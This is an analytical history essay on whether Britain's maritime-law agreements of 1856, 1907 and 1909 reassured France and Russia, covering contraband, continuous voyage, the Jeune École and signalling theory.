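# Did British legal self-restraint at sea reassure rival powers before 1914?

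## What Britain promised, and how a promise could reassure a rival

In Paris in 1856, The Hague in 1907 and London in 1909, Britain, which had the world's strongest navy, signed or helped to negotiate three agreements on what a country at war may do to merchant ships and their cargoes. Each limited, or would have limited, how Britain could use its sea power. France, Russia, the United States and Germany had to decide how far to trust Britain's commitments, and whether to change their war plans or fleets because of them. Governments and companies now face a similar problem when the leading developer of artificial intelligence, or the state behind it, promises not to misuse its lead.

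Britain imported much of its food, so it needed a fleet able to keep the shipping lanes open, and a fleet that could do that could also close them to everyone else. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used this case to show that, whatever the British intended, their navy was a danger to any state with a coast to raid, trade to cut or colonies to isolate. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, assured King Edward VII that Germany ran no risk like Britain's, since "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". But Germans knew that Britain could hurt them without getting near Berlin, because in any quarrel their colonies and merchant ships were, in a phrase that Jervis quotes, "hostages for England to take".

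### A cargo of wheat for Germany

Belligerent rights are what a state at war may legally do to ships and goods at sea, including those of neutrals. An imagined voyage during a war between Britain and Germany shows how these rights fit together. The United States and the Netherlands are neutral and expect to go on trading with both sides. A dealer in New York loads wheat on a Dutch steamer bound for Rotterdam, where barges are waiting to take the wheat up the Rhine into Germany. In the English Channel, a British cruiser orders the steamer to stop.

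The cruiser's captain may send officers aboard to read the ship's papers and inspect the cargo, because a belligerent has a right to search any merchant ship on the high seas. Her flag largely determines what he may do next. If she were German, he could seize her and any German goods in her hold under the right of capture. A prize court, which belonged to the captor's own country, would then decide whether to award the ship and goods to the captor or release them. The United States long wanted to abolish this kind of capture, except for contraband and breach of blockade. This proposal was known as the immunity of private property at sea, and none of the three agreements went that far.

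But the steamer is Dutch, so the captain needs a better reason. He might find it in the law of contraband, which covers goods that a neutral may not carry to a state at war. Drawing on the official prize manual of 1888, Frei (2013) explains in *Great Britain, Contraband and Future Maritime Conflict (1885–1916)* that British practice divided contraband into two kinds. Absolute contraband meant goods for direct military use, such as arms, ammunition and uniforms. Conditional contraband meant mainly civilian goods that an army could also use, such as coal, timber and food, and a captor could take these only if they were on their way to the enemy's forces or government. He could therefore seize wheat bound for the German army but not the same wheat bound for the bakers of Cologne, and he could not tell which it was by inspecting the grain.

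Blockade gave a naval captain a second reason to seize a merchant ship. A belligerent that stationed warships off Hamburg and Bremen could lawfully close those ports to all ships, whatever their nationality or cargo, but it could not close Rotterdam, a neutral port.

The remaining question is whether the wheat's onward trip by barge counts. If only the steamer's voyage counts, the wheat is going from one neutral country to another and the captain must let it pass. Under the doctrine of continuous voyage, the whole journey counts, so the wheat is going to Germany and Rotterdam is only a stop on the way. The doctrine had British origins in the Seven Years' War, but an American court gave it its broadest form. During the American Civil War, Frei recounts, a Union cruiser seized the British ship *Springbok* on her way to Nassau, a neutral port in the Bahamas. The Supreme Court held that the cargo's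 real destination was a Confederate port under blockade, and that the stop at Nassau did not protect the owners' goods. Railways made the doctrine both more important and harder to apply, because goods now travelled far inland and a captor had to prove where they would end up.

### The three agreements, and the one that was binding

The delegates who had just ended the Crimean War signed the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, usually called the Declaration of Paris, on 16 April 1856. It consists of four short rules:

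1. Privateering, the licensing of private ships to prey on enemy trade, is abolished.
2. A neutral flag protects enemy goods, except contraband.
3. Neutral goods are safe on an enemy ship, except contraband.
4. A blockade binds neutrals only if it is effective, which means that the blockader keeps enough ships on the spot really to prevent access to the enemy's coast.

Britain and France had already agreed in 1854 to follow the second and third rules in their war against Russia, and both sides in that war had renounced privateering, according to lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856*, a page in a Swedish legal database. In 1856 Britain made its acceptance of the terms permanent and extended it to wars against any other signatory.

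Britain gave up the most under the second rule. Before 1854 a British captain who found German-owned wheat in a Dutch ship could take it. Afterwards he had to leave it alone unless he could show that it was contraband. Half a century later, the British lawyer Norman Bentwich counted the lost right among the most powerful belligerent rights the country had possessed. Britain lost much of its power to cut off an enemy's commerce, since enemy merchants could now send their goods under a neutral flag. It kept the right to capture enemy merchant ships and any enemy goods aboard them.

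The exception for contraband meant that a state could deprive the second rule of most of its effect without breaking it. The Declaration does not define contraband, so, as Frei points out, each belligerent stayed free to draw up its own list. France put rice on its list in 1885, during a war with China, over strong British protests. Russia declared coal and cotton absolute contraband in 1904, during its war with Japan, and withdrew them only after weeks of negotiation with Britain. British ministers listed food as conditional contraband during the Boer War, but dropped the idea when the government's Law Officers warned them how an enemy might use the precedent.

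The Declaration's last clause makes it binding only between states that have joined it. Nearly all states joined. The United States stayed out because other powers had not accepted its amendment to exempt private property altogether, but in 1861 and again in 1898 it announced that it would follow the rules during the war it was then fighting.

The second agreement dealt with a different weakness, that every captor judged its own captures. Under the *Convention (XII) relative to the Creation of an International Prize Court* (1907), national prize courts would still hear each case first. The loser could then appeal to fifteen judges at The Hague, on the facts as well as the law. Eight powers, including Britain and Germany, would always have a judge on the bench, and the smaller states would take turns. A neutral could appeal any judgment that affected its property. An enemy trader could appeal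 only in narrower circumstances, such as when the goods had been on a neutral ship or the captor had broken a treaty in force between the two belligerents. If the court found a capture void, it could order the captor to return the ship or cargo, and it could set damages. If the court had existed, it could have ordered Britain to return the New York dealer's wheat even after a British judge had ruled against him.

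The law the judges would apply was less clear. Under Article 7, they were to apply any treaty that covered the point, then the general rules of international law, and, failing both, "the general principles of justice and equity". The Hague conference had just shown that the powers disagreed about many of the rules. Britain was unwilling to let foreign judges fill those gaps, so it called the naval powers to London to settle the rules.

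Ten states produced the *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909), known as the Declaration of London. Its chapter on contraband replaced each belligerent's own list with three common ones. The first has eleven classes of absolute contraband, nearly all of them weapons or military equipment. The second has fourteen classes of conditional contraband, starting with foodstuffs and including fuel, railway stock and money. The third is a free list of seventeen classes that no belligerent may treat as contraband, including raw cotton, rubber, metallic ores, hides and fertilisers. A state may add to the first two lists by giving notice, but it may not change the free list.

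The negotiators then took up destination, the hard part of the wheat case. They kept continuous voyage for absolute contraband, so under Article 30 a captor may seize rifles bound for Germany however many times they change ship or train. They gave it up for conditional contraband. Article 35 allows capture only if the ship herself is bound for enemy territory or the enemy's forces and will not unload the goods at a neutral port on the way. The ship's papers settle where she will unload, unless she is found clearly off the course they show and cannot explain why. If the British captain reads "Rotterdam" in the Dutch steamer's papers, he therefore has to let her go, even if he knows that a German army contractor has paid for every sack. Article 36 makes an exception for an enemy with no coast. This would have fitted the Boer republics, which drew their supplies through neutral ports, but not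 Germany.

The chapter on blockade removes the other legal ground for seizing the same cargo. It repeats the requirement that a blockade be effective, forbids blockading ships from barring access to neutral ports, and allows captures only in the area where the blockading warships are operating. Article 19 rules out capture for breach of blockade while a ship is heading for a port that is not blockaded, whatever the later destination of ship or cargo. This rejects the *Springbok* doctrine in the law of blockade. Together, Articles 19 and 35 would have allowed food and fuel to reach Germany through Rotterdam without the British navy being legally able to stop them.

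The table sets out what a British captain could have done with various cargoes if the port in question was not under blockade.

| Cargo and ship | Under the 1856 rules alone | Under the 1909 Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| German-owned wheat, German ship | Take it | Take it |
| Wheat for the German army, Dutch ship to Hamburg | Take it, if Britain lists wheat as contraband | Take it |
| Wheat for the German army, Dutch ship to Rotterdam | Disputed: depends on continuous voyage | Let it pass |
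| Rifles for the German army, Dutch ship to Rotterdam | Disputed: depends on continuous voyage | Take them |
| Raw cotton for German mills, Dutch ship to Hamburg | Depends on Britain's contraband list | Let it pass |

Of the three agreements, only the Declaration of Paris was ever in force. lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (XII) on the International Prize Court, 1907* records that no state ratified the convention and that the court never came into existence. The Dutch government's treaty register, under the heading *Convention relative to the establishment of an International Prize Court* (1907), shows one accession, by Nicaragua in December 1909. The Declaration of London failed with it, and its signatories never ratified it. Scott's *The Declaration of London* (1919) reprints a 1912 address in which Elihu Root, a former American Secretary of State, lamented that the House of Commons had passed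 the bill to give effect to both texts but the House of Lords had rejected it.

A preliminary provision in the London text complicates this slightly. In it, the signatories agreed that the rules "correspond in substance" with principles of international law that states already recognised. A lawyer could argue from this that the rules bound every state even without ratification. A country could not safely rely on that argument to protect its food supply, least of all in the case of Article 35, which settled a point on which the powers had openly disagreed.

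Even if fully ratified, the later texts would have left states ways out of their obligations. Both would have applied only if every belligerent was a party, so a single ally outside the treaty could have released all the others. A state could have left the Declaration of London after its first twelve years, on a year's notice, whereas the Declaration of Paris has no withdrawal clause.

All three limited how a navy could use its ships, but none took a ship away from Britain or stopped it from building another. A government that breaks a limit on capability, such as a ceiling on battleships, needs years to build the extra ships, and rivals can watch the construction. It can break a rule about contraband as soon as it sends a telegram to its captains. A rival's naval staff had to plan for Britain doing this, with a fleet as large as it would have been had nobody signed anything.

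### How a signature can change a rival's mind

Reassurance means persuading a rival that one is less likely to harm it than it thought, so that it has less reason to arm or attack. States need it because of what Jervis called the security dilemma: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A government that builds warships to protect its food supply, for example, frightens other governments that have a food supply to protect. If they build warships in reply, the first government takes their ships as proof of hostility, and countries that only want to be left alone can end up in an arms race.

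One remedy Jervis discusses is for a state to make its rival less vulnerable, though doing so gives up some of its power to coerce. Around 1960 some American analysts thought the United States would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a government that cannot be disarmed by surprise has less reason to panic. Articles 19 and 35 look like a naval version of this. They would have given Germany a protected supply line and reduced Britain's leverage. But unlike a concrete silo, which still protects a missile after relations break down, a treaty gives protection only as long as the other side wishes to keep it.

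Jervis also names two obstacles that especially affect promises about war. The first is that leaders cannot bind their successors, however sincere they are. The second is that inspection, which eases the dilemma in many arms agreements, helps little with such promises. An inspector can count battleships in a dockyard in peacetime, but cannot check how Britain will treat a Dutch steamer in a war that has not begun. Rivals could and did study how the British behaved in smaller wars, but a small war does not put a government under the same pressure as a large one.

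So a promise needs something to make it credible. Theorists look for a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile intentions would find too burdensome to imitate. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can sink costs, which means bearing them at once, whatever happens later, as when a government spends money to mobilise troops. Or a leader can tie hands by arranging to suffer a penalty later, in Fearon's account from voters and other domestic audiences, if the commitment fails. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who applied it in the 1950s to American promises to defend allies, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied the distinction to international institutions,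 which may work as commitments, costly signals, or both.

By this standard, the British agreements involved almost no sunk costs. Signing them required only the expense of a conference, and nobody proposed a real sacrifice such as scrapping ten battleships. If the promises meant anything to a rival, it was because they tied Britain's hands, which depended on someone being able to punish Britain for breaking them. The British public was unlikely to do so, since a public at war is more likely to cheer the seizure of enemy food than to vote a government out over it. Neutrals were more likely to act. American or Dutch shippers who lost cargoes would complain to their governments, and a strong neutral might retaliate or even join the other side. The prize court would have added a formal penalty by letting foreign judges make Britain pay damages, which helps to explain why the project mattered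 more than its dry text suggests.

A rival can calculate how much a signal should change its opinion. Britain counts as "restrained" here if it would leave most of a rival's seaborne trade alone in a war, even when seizing it would help. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that Britain is restrained, and a 90% chance that a restrained Britain would sign an agreement like the Declaration of London. How much a British signature should reassure the rival then depends on how likely Britain would be to sign if it meant to seize whatever it could.

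If it would sign with probability 0.8, the signature is nearly worthless. Picture a hundred equally likely Britains. Forty are restrained, and 36 of them sign. Sixty are unrestrained, and 48 of them sign. Of the 84 signatures, 36 come from a restrained Britain, which is 43%. The rival started at 40% and has learned almost nothing. But if an unrestrained Britain would sign with probability only 0.2, just 12 of the sixty do so. The restrained ones now account for 36 signatures out of 48, and the rival's estimate jumps to 75%. In symbols, with R for restrained, U for unrestrained and S for signing:

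P(R | S) = P(S | R) P(R) / [P(S | R) P(R) + P(S | U) P(U)]

The sincerity of the British delegates enters the calculation only through P(S | R), which is 0.9 in both cases. The answer rises from 43% to 75% because a Britain that did not mean to keep its promise would lose more by signing in the second case.

A rival could find respectable evidence either way on whether Britain gave up much by signing. Scott's collection includes Bentwich's judgment that Britain in 1909 had not surrendered "a single established belligerent right of value" and had gained safeguards for its trade as a neutral. If he was right, even a predatory British government had good reason to sign, and 0.8 is the better guess. Frei's account supports this view, since Britain had stayed neutral in every international war of the later nineteenth century until the Boer War, and as a neutral it wanted other navies kept off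 its ships. But a school of British naval opinion fought the Declaration bitterly because it thought the country was giving away real power. A foreign reader who took those critics seriously would have put the figure nearer 0.2. The more the code seemed to weaken British power, the more Britain's signature could reassure a rival.

An estimate matters only if it changes what the rival does. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this step in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a simple numerical version. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner, 0 if both defect, and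 −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits a cooperative partner, with the other values unchanged, so it always prefers to defect. Neither state knows which kind the other is. Trust, in this model, is the probability that the other is benign.

Take a benign state whose trust is p, and suppose that it expects a benign partner to cooperate and a hostile one to defect. Cooperating is worth 2p − (1 − p) to it, and defecting is worth p. Cooperation is the better choice once p passes one half. The rival in the British example began at 40%. A signature that takes it to 43% leaves it arming as before, and one that takes it to 75% carries it over the line. (The threshold comes from these particular payoffs. A state that stood to lose far more from being deceived, as one that relied on imported food might, would demand much more than 50%.)

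Kydd's game has two rounds, and the stakes can be smaller in the first. If they are tiny, a hostile state will cooperate at first so that it can cheat later, when it gains more from cheating. Both types of state then behave the same way, which game theorists call pooling, and the observer learns nothing. If the first-round stakes are very large, a frightened benign state will not take the risk. In between, only benign states cooperate, so cooperation proves good intentions. Critics call this the Goldilocks problem and doubt that real states often find this middle range. Kydd replied that a middle range always exists. That is true for the payoffs above, but the range can be narrow. When trust starts at 40%, the first-round stakes must be between 0.8 and 4 times those of the second. When trust starts at 10%, they must be between 0.2 and 0.25 times those of the second.

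Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory experiment. Benign players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But they cooperated much less often than the model implies, and low initial trust held them back more than it should have. Even the best signals left players quite unsure of each other. A laboratory experiment with small rewards is limited evidence about how cabinets made decisions about fleets. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a well-designed promise would have reassured suspicious admirals as much as the model predicts.

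A maritime code signed in peacetime fits this model poorly. Britain would lose nothing by complying with it until a war came, so the first round has almost no stakes and even a hostile government could behave well in it. On theory alone, we should expect the British promises to have been weak signals, and the fear of angering neutrals to have been the main thing that could have strengthened them.

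### What would count as evidence

Archival records can help show whether Britain's rivals were in fact reassured. Private statements are better evidence than public ones. A foreign minister who praised British moderation in a speech may have been flattering London, but one who relied on it in a confidential letter to his own navy probably meant it. War plans are stronger evidence still, because mistakes in them could get people killed. A general staff that trusted the rules would count on importing food through neutral ports, while one that did not would store grain or plan for a short war.

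Naval budgets are evidence of whether any belief in British restraint affected rivals' shipbuilding. They are also the easiest record to misread, since governments build warships for many reasons and a fall in spending soon after a treaty may have nothing to do with it. The debates in which ministers defended the estimates help to identify the reasons for a change. Conference votes are the weakest evidence of trust, because a government that voted for tighter limits on belligerent rights may have wanted them because it expected the worst of Britain.

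Together, these records can support four findings about each rival. The first is that its government believed the promise and relied on it. In the example, this would mean that the estimate rose and the government changed its conduct as a result, by building fewer ships than planned or adopting a war plan that would fail if Britain broke its word.

A second possibility is that the government believed Britain's promise to respect neutral cargoes but may have kept building battleships because it wanted colonies, prestige, or a fleet to use against someone else. Budgets alone cannot show whether a government had such motives or disbelieved the promise, so the private papers matter.

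Third, the rival government may have discounted the promise because it could be revoked, even without thinking that the British were lying. Suppose it has reached the hopeful estimate of 75% for British intentions, but sees an even chance that the pressure of a long war would make a restrained British government drop the rules. It would then put the chance that its trade will be safe at about 38%, slightly lower than its initial estimate for British intentions alone. Jervis's point about successors is a reason to discount the promise in this way, and so is every exit clause in the treaties.

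The last finding is that the rival read the promise as a trick. The signature then lowers trust instead of leaving it unchanged, because the rival thinks an unrestrained Britain more likely to sign than a restrained one. Suppose the rival puts the chance of signing at 95% for an unrestrained Britain and 60% for a restrained one. If it at first thought there was a 40% chance that Britain was restrained, the signature lowers that estimate to 30%. Grey worried about this kind of reading. Before the Hague conference of 1907, an official committee proposed that Britain should offer to abolish contraband altogether. Frei quotes Grey's instruction to the British delegation not to take the lead, because so novel a proposal from Britain "may arouse more suspicion" in a European neighbour than the same idea from a power that was not a rival. The suspicion would have had some basis. With contraband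 abolished, blockade would have been the only lawful way to stop neutral trade, and only a great navy could keep up an effective blockade.

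## France and Russia after 1856

Until about 1904, France and Russia were the powers Britain most feared at sea. Both signed the Declaration of Paris in 1856, so both could claim its protection in a war with Britain. French and Russian officers nevertheless based their war plans on how easily they could hurt British trade. If the Declaration's protection had reassured them, they might have planned for a war in which British cruisers let French or Russian goods pass under neutral flags.

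### The bargain of 1854

In the first weeks of 1854 Britain and France were preparing to fight Russia together, but their navies followed opposite rules on seizing cargo. British captains took Russian goods out of Swedish ships, then released the ships with their freight paid, and they returned any Swedish goods found in Russian ships. French captains let Russian goods pass in Swedish ships but confiscated Swedish goods in Russian ones. Swedish merchants who met both fleets would have been exposed to seizures under both rules.

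Piggott (1919), in *The Declaration of Paris 1856*, printed many of the letters and telegrams in which the allies settled the matter. He was a British lawyer who loathed the treaty, so his commentary needs care, but the letters are good evidence of what a French minister thought of British restraint. The foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, proposed that each ally give up, for the length of the war, any practice the other considered illegal. Neither would have to admit it had been wrong. Britain would stop taking enemy goods from neutral ships, and France would stop taking neutral goods from enemy ships, although this would cost French sailors a good deal of prize money.

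Drouyn was thinking mainly of the neutrals. Sweden and Denmark had announced on 2 January that they would stay neutral and expected security for their ships and cargoes. Russia was courting the United States and hoped to license American citizens as privateers. In a memoir of 1868, Drouyn recalled warning the British that if the allies revived their old claims at sea, they might also revive the old resistance and drive the neutrals to side with Russia. The British saw his point but, as he remembered it, no British government could openly abandon the country's old maritime law.

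The deal nearly broke down over a clause in the British draft that barred neutrals from any trade the enemy had closed to them in peacetime, such as trade along its coast. British prize courts had enforced this rule in earlier wars. Drouyn replied that France could not proclaim a rule it had always opposed and had signed treaties against. By his account, the British cabinet met again at the last moment and struck the clause out.

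Drouyn, a French minister, saw Britain's restraint at first hand and did not attribute it to British moderation. He wrote in his memoir that neutrals were still frightened by the memory of British cruisers constantly violating their flag in the last wars. He relied on pressure from an insistent ally and from neutrals who might side with Russia. He may have exaggerated his foresight in a memoir written after the policy succeeded, but he made much the same argument in his letters of March 1854.

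British politicians were open about how little they were giving up. Thomas Milner Gibson, who urged the concession in the House of Commons, said Britain would keep the power to use "those extreme rights whenever we think fit". He also thought searching neutral ships for enemy goods was useless in this war, because most Russian produce on the high seas no longer belonged to Russians. A French reader of that debate could have concluded that Britain's concession to its allies and the neutrals was temporary and gave up nothing Britain needed at the time.

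### How French readers took the treaty

The Declaration of Paris made the temporary concession permanent two years later, and British ministers then had to defend it at home. Lord Palmerston, the Prime Minister, told the Commons that Britain had gained more than anyone from the change. Lord Clarendon, the Foreign Secretary, told the House of Lords that a trading people like the British could only benefit greatly from the end of privateering. Brongniart (1904) put both remarks at the front of *Les corsaires et la guerre maritime*, where he argued that France should bring privateers back. Although he was a lawyer at the appeal court in Poitiers, he called the legal side of the question very secondary where national defence was at stake.

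Palmerston and Clarendon had to persuade Parliament that the treaty benefited Britain, but to reassure a rival they would have had to show that it hurt Britain. Brongniart concluded that the treaty served British interests, as one would expect of someone who had read only the speeches.

Modern scholarship partly supports him. Lemnitzer's *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014) treats the Declaration as an aggressive and successful British move to deprive the United States of its main weapon in a war with Britain. Hattendorf (2015), reviewing the book, writes that most other countries had by then largely forgotten privateering as a weapon. France therefore lost little by giving it up, but could see that Britain had asked for the ban in its own interest.

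Not everyone thought Britain had gained on balance. Piggott complained that British politicians had adopted the very doctrines Napoleon had used to try to break Britain's supremacy at sea. But Britain, like any belligerent, could lengthen its list of contraband to recover part of what it had given up.

The Declaration still allowed a navy to raid merchant shipping with its own cruisers, and France did so in its war with Prussia in 1870 and 1871. French warships attacked German merchant ships around the world, hunting them as far as American waters, as Hattendorf relates. French officers now began to think seriously about raiding British shipping in the same way.

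### A plan to raise insurance rates

The idea was older than the treaty. In an 1832 text included in the anthology Études marines (2025), the French naval officer Jean Grivel pointed out that France had few merchant ships and Britain had 25,000. He thought France could lose nearly all of its own without much harm, while its raiders inflicted enormous losses. Even if the raiders caught little, he argued, the British would have to sail in convoy, and higher freight and insurance costs would price them out of foreign markets.

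Steam and industry made this more tempting. Hobson (1996), in *The German School of Naval Thought*, describes how France tried for twenty years to beat Britain with better warships, a competition that culminated in three arms races. By 1865 Britain could clearly outspend France, but it could also no longer feed itself. In 1869 another officer, Richild Grivel, proposed that France raid trade in a war with Britain and keep its battleships for weaker enemies on the Continent. After Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1871, the French army took priority for funding, which made a cheap way of fighting Britain even more attractive.

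The officers and writers who took up the cause in the 1870s and 1880s became known as the Jeune École, or "young school". Their leaders were Admiral Théophile Aube and the journalist Gabriel Charmes. They wanted swarms of small, fast torpedo boats to threaten British battleships and keep them in port, while cruisers hunted merchant ships on the open sea. They expected insurance rates to rise so far that unemployment and unrest would force the British government to make peace. As Hobson stresses, they did not expect to starve Britain.

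A simple example shows why this seemed possible. Suppose a steamer and her cargo are worth £50,000, and each voyage earns her owner £2,000. If raiders catch one ship in a hundred, insurers must charge at least £500 to cover the risk, and the voyage is still profitable. If raiders catch one in 25, the premium reaches £2,000 and the owner has no reason to sail. Raiders can therefore stop the trade by catching one ship in 25, or fewer if frightened insurers charge more than the risk justifies.

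According to *Études marines*, Confederate raiders in the American Civil War captured only 105,000 tons of a Northern merchant fleet of 2.5 million, or about 4%. But panic and soaring insurance rates drove owners to move another 775,000 tons to neutral flags, more than seven times the tonnage captured. Elleman and Paine (2013), in *Commerce Raiding*, put the permanent loss to the American flag higher, at more than half of the merchant fleet. Aube cited the raiders' cruises as proof that a country's command of the sea no longer protected its trade.

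The example also points to a weakness in the plan that the Jeune École tended to obscure with its talk of ruined commerce. American owners escaped by changing flags, and British merchants could do something similar by hiring neutral ships. Under the second rule of 1856, British-owned wheat in a Dutch or American ship would be safe from French cruisers unless France could treat it as contraband. British shipowners might go bankrupt, but Britain could still import food. A French raider would therefore have seen the Declaration mainly as a limit on what France could do to Britain.

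### What Aube thought of the laws of war

Aube did not intend to respect such limits. In an 1882 article he called the phrase "the rights of war" a monstrous association of words. He argued that a people resorts to war when force has denied its rights, and that the aim of war is to do the enemy as much harm as possible. Since wealth pays for war, he considered it a duty to attack the sources of an enemy's wealth.

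Aube spelled out what this meant in 1885, in a passage that Études marines reprints. In the past, he wrote, a raider put some of its own men aboard a captured ship and sent her to port, or took off the crew and sank her. He then described a torpedo boat with two officners and twelve men that sights a rich liner carrying several hundred people. The torpedo boat cannot spare a crew to take the liner to port, and if it announces itself, the liner can sink it with one well-aimed shell. So it will follow out of sight until dark and then sink the liner with her cargo, crew and passengers, and its captain will continue his cruise with an easy mind. Aube dismissed any new codes that diplomats might draw up as rights "without sanction", with nobody to enforce them.

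This was a French threat, but Aube was also forecasting what the stronger side would do. In 1882 he predicted that ironclad fleets with command of the sea would run out of enemy fleets to fight and would attack coastal towns, fortified or not, to burn them or hold them to ransom. In the same article he granted that Britain had command of the sea and that its ironclad fleet had no rival. By his own reasoning, French towns had the most to fear. He cited the German bombardments of Strasbourg and Péronne in the war of 1870 as evidence that such attacks were coming back. He also offered, with heavy irony, Nelson's attack on neutral Denmark at Copenhagen in 1801 as an example of how people had obeyed the laws of war in an age that professed to honour them.

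Aube did not rely on British restraint. He thought that no state, including his own, would keep a rule like the Declaration of Paris under pressure, so he was not accusing the British in particular of planning to cheat. He hoped that the horrors of war without such rules would eventually make people give up war. *Études marines* adds that he regarded limits on war as terms that the powerful dictate to the weak. On that view, a British promise of restraint was suspect from the start, since Britain was the most powerful state at sea and had helped to write the rules.

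It is unclear how far Aube spoke for France. He became navy minister in 1886, which suggests that his views had not hurt his career, but manoeuvres that year showed that torpedo boats were too fragile to stay at sea for long, and he left office in 1887. *Vice-Admiral Hyacinthe Laurent Théophile Aube*, a page on GlobalSecurity.org, reports without citing a source that the British government asked the French government whether it stood behind his articles, and that the French government disowned them. It adds that British observers thought the disavowal worthless because Aube was appointed minister immediately afterwards. If this account is accurate, the British discounted French assurances much as Aube discounted British ones.

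The French navy could adopt part of his strategy without sharing his philosophy. Hobson writes that after thirty years of argument it settled on roughly what Richild Grivel had proposed in 1869, which was to use raiders against Britain and battleships against everyone else. That plan depended on Britain's need for imports. It would have worked just as well, or as badly, if Britain had kept every rule of 1856, because France had comparatively little shipping for the British to take. British legal restraint therefore offered France little reassurance.

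### Rice for China

France tested the gap in the treaty in 1885, during a war with China. On 20 February its ambassador told the British government that France would treat rice as contraband. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Granville, answered within a week that this was contrary to the law of nations. As Frei recounts, Granville insisted that French prize courts judge each cargo separately and require evidence that it was meant for the Chinese forces.

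Very little British trade was at stake, and the French seized no British ships. The government worried that in a future war France might declare wheat bound for Liverpool contraband too. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Selborne, wrote in March that the right of neutrals to carry provisions was "of most vital importance to all nations who, like ourselves", lived on imported food. If France could declare food contraband, neutral ships would no longer be a safe way of supplying Britain, and the weakness in the Jeune École's plan would disappear.

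French officials almost certainly noticed that the British reading of the law suited Britain's need for imported food. That self-interest gave them some reason to trust it, because a government that depends on a rule has good reason not to undermine it, and a self-interested promise may be more reliable than a generous one while the interest lasts. Britain's interest in the rule on food was strongest when it was a neutral trader or when an enemy was raiding its imports. It would be weakest in a war against an enemy that imported food and could not threaten Britain's supply. No rival had yet seen Britain fight a naval war of that kind under the rules of 1856, so the French had to judge from argument alone how Britain would behave.

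### Russia and the Volunteer Fleet

Russia had wanted the second rule, that a neutral flag covers enemy goods, long before Britain accepted it. In 1780 Catherine the Great organised a league of neutrals, the Armed Neutrality, to defend the principle. When Britain attacked the Dutch soon afterwards, Catherine told her minister in Stockholm she was certain the real reason was that they had joined her league. Despite her victories, she did not get Britain to accept the rule. Russia obtained that agreement in 1856, after its defeat in the Crimean War.

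Russia would have gone further than the 1856 Declaration of Paris. *Military Manners and Customs*, by the English writer James Farrer, lists Russia among the powers that were ready to accept the American amendment exempting all private property at sea from capture. Russia therefore thought a wider rule would be useful, which could have been because it trusted Britain to obey such a rule or because it feared what Britain would do without one.

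In the same peace, the victors imposed a very different kind of limit on Russia, one on capability, by forbidding it to keep a war fleet in the Black Sea. In 1870, while France was losing its war against Prussia, the Russian government announced that it would no longer be bound by the ban, and the other powers accepted this the next year. Russian ministers therefore knew from their own conduct that a great power might renounce treaty limits. They never renounced the Declaration of Paris, which restricted them much less.

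The Declaration of Paris hurt Russia mainly by depriving it of privateers, which the tsar's government had hoped to recruit in the United States in 1854. Russians found a substitute in 1878, when their country was close to war with Britain. Russia had just beaten Turkey, and British warships had passed through the Dardanelles to warn the Russians away from Constantinople. A public subscription raised the money to buy fast German liners, which the navy could arm and use as cruisers against British trade. In peacetime the ships of this Volunteer Fleet carried passengers and cargo, and many came to work the route between Odessa and the Russian Far East.

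Under the Declaration, a ship that naval officers commanded and the state controlled was not a privateer, even if she had recently been a merchant ship. Prussia had tried something similar in 1870 by inviting shipowners to lend their vessels to a volunteer navy. France complained to London that this was privateering under another name, but the British government's Law Officers thought there was a real difference. Brongniart still called the practice a grave and delicate question in 1904. The Declaration Britain signed had ended its enemies' right to license raiders, but within a generation Russia had legally recovered much of the same threat.

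The Volunteer Fleet is little evidence of whether Russia trusted Britain, because an admiral who was sure that the British would respect neutral cargoes would still have wanted ships to attack British cargoes. It does show that Russian strategists thought danger to British trade would deter Britain.

### The contraband dispute of 1904

Russia's war with Japan in 1904 turned both the Volunteer Fleet and contraband into open disputes with Britain, which was neutral but allied to Japan. Two of the fleet's steamers left the Black Sea as merchant ships, because treaties closed the Turkish Straits to warships, and then hoisted naval colours. One of them captured the British liner *Malacca* in the Red Sea. The British argued that the raider was either a merchant ship, with no right to stop anyone, or a warship that had broken the treaties on the Straits. Russia released the liner and called off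 the raiders.

The quarrel over the Russian list of contraband lasted longer. Russia made coal and cotton absolute contraband, claiming the right to seize them on their way to any Japanese buyer, including a cotton mill. Britain replied that the goods were innocent. Frei reports that in several cases Russian warships sank British ships they suspected of carrying contraband. The British thought this unlawful, and it also destroyed the evidence that a prize court would have needed. Merchants in the China trade complained that business was paralysed.

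Officials in London looked for ways to retaliate. They considered forbidding Russian warships to take on coal, a serious threat to a navy that wanted to send ships from the Baltic to the Pacific. They also drew up a plan for a neutral zone in which no belligerent could search ships for contraband, but dropped it because it would also restrict Britain when Britain was at war. After some weeks of talks, Russia took coal and cotton off the absolute list, which left them at most conditional contraband.

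Russia gave way to a strong neutral during a war that was going badly. British legal arguments and fear of a second enemy may both have contributed, but the outcome alone is not enough to tell how much each mattered. Either way, it is a clear case of what Drouyn had counted on fifty years earlier: a belligerent claimed broad rights, neutral traders lost money, and their government pressed the belligerent until it gave up the policy.

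That should have reassured Russia somewhat about Britain, which would face angry neutrals of its own in any large war. British planners were coming to this view. In December 1904 a secret paper for the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on strategy, argued that Britain would gain little from capturing contraband bound for a continental enemy through neutral ports. The paper was better evidence of future restraint than any treaty because it was a private calculation of British interests, but because it was secret, it could not reassure anyone in St Petersburg.

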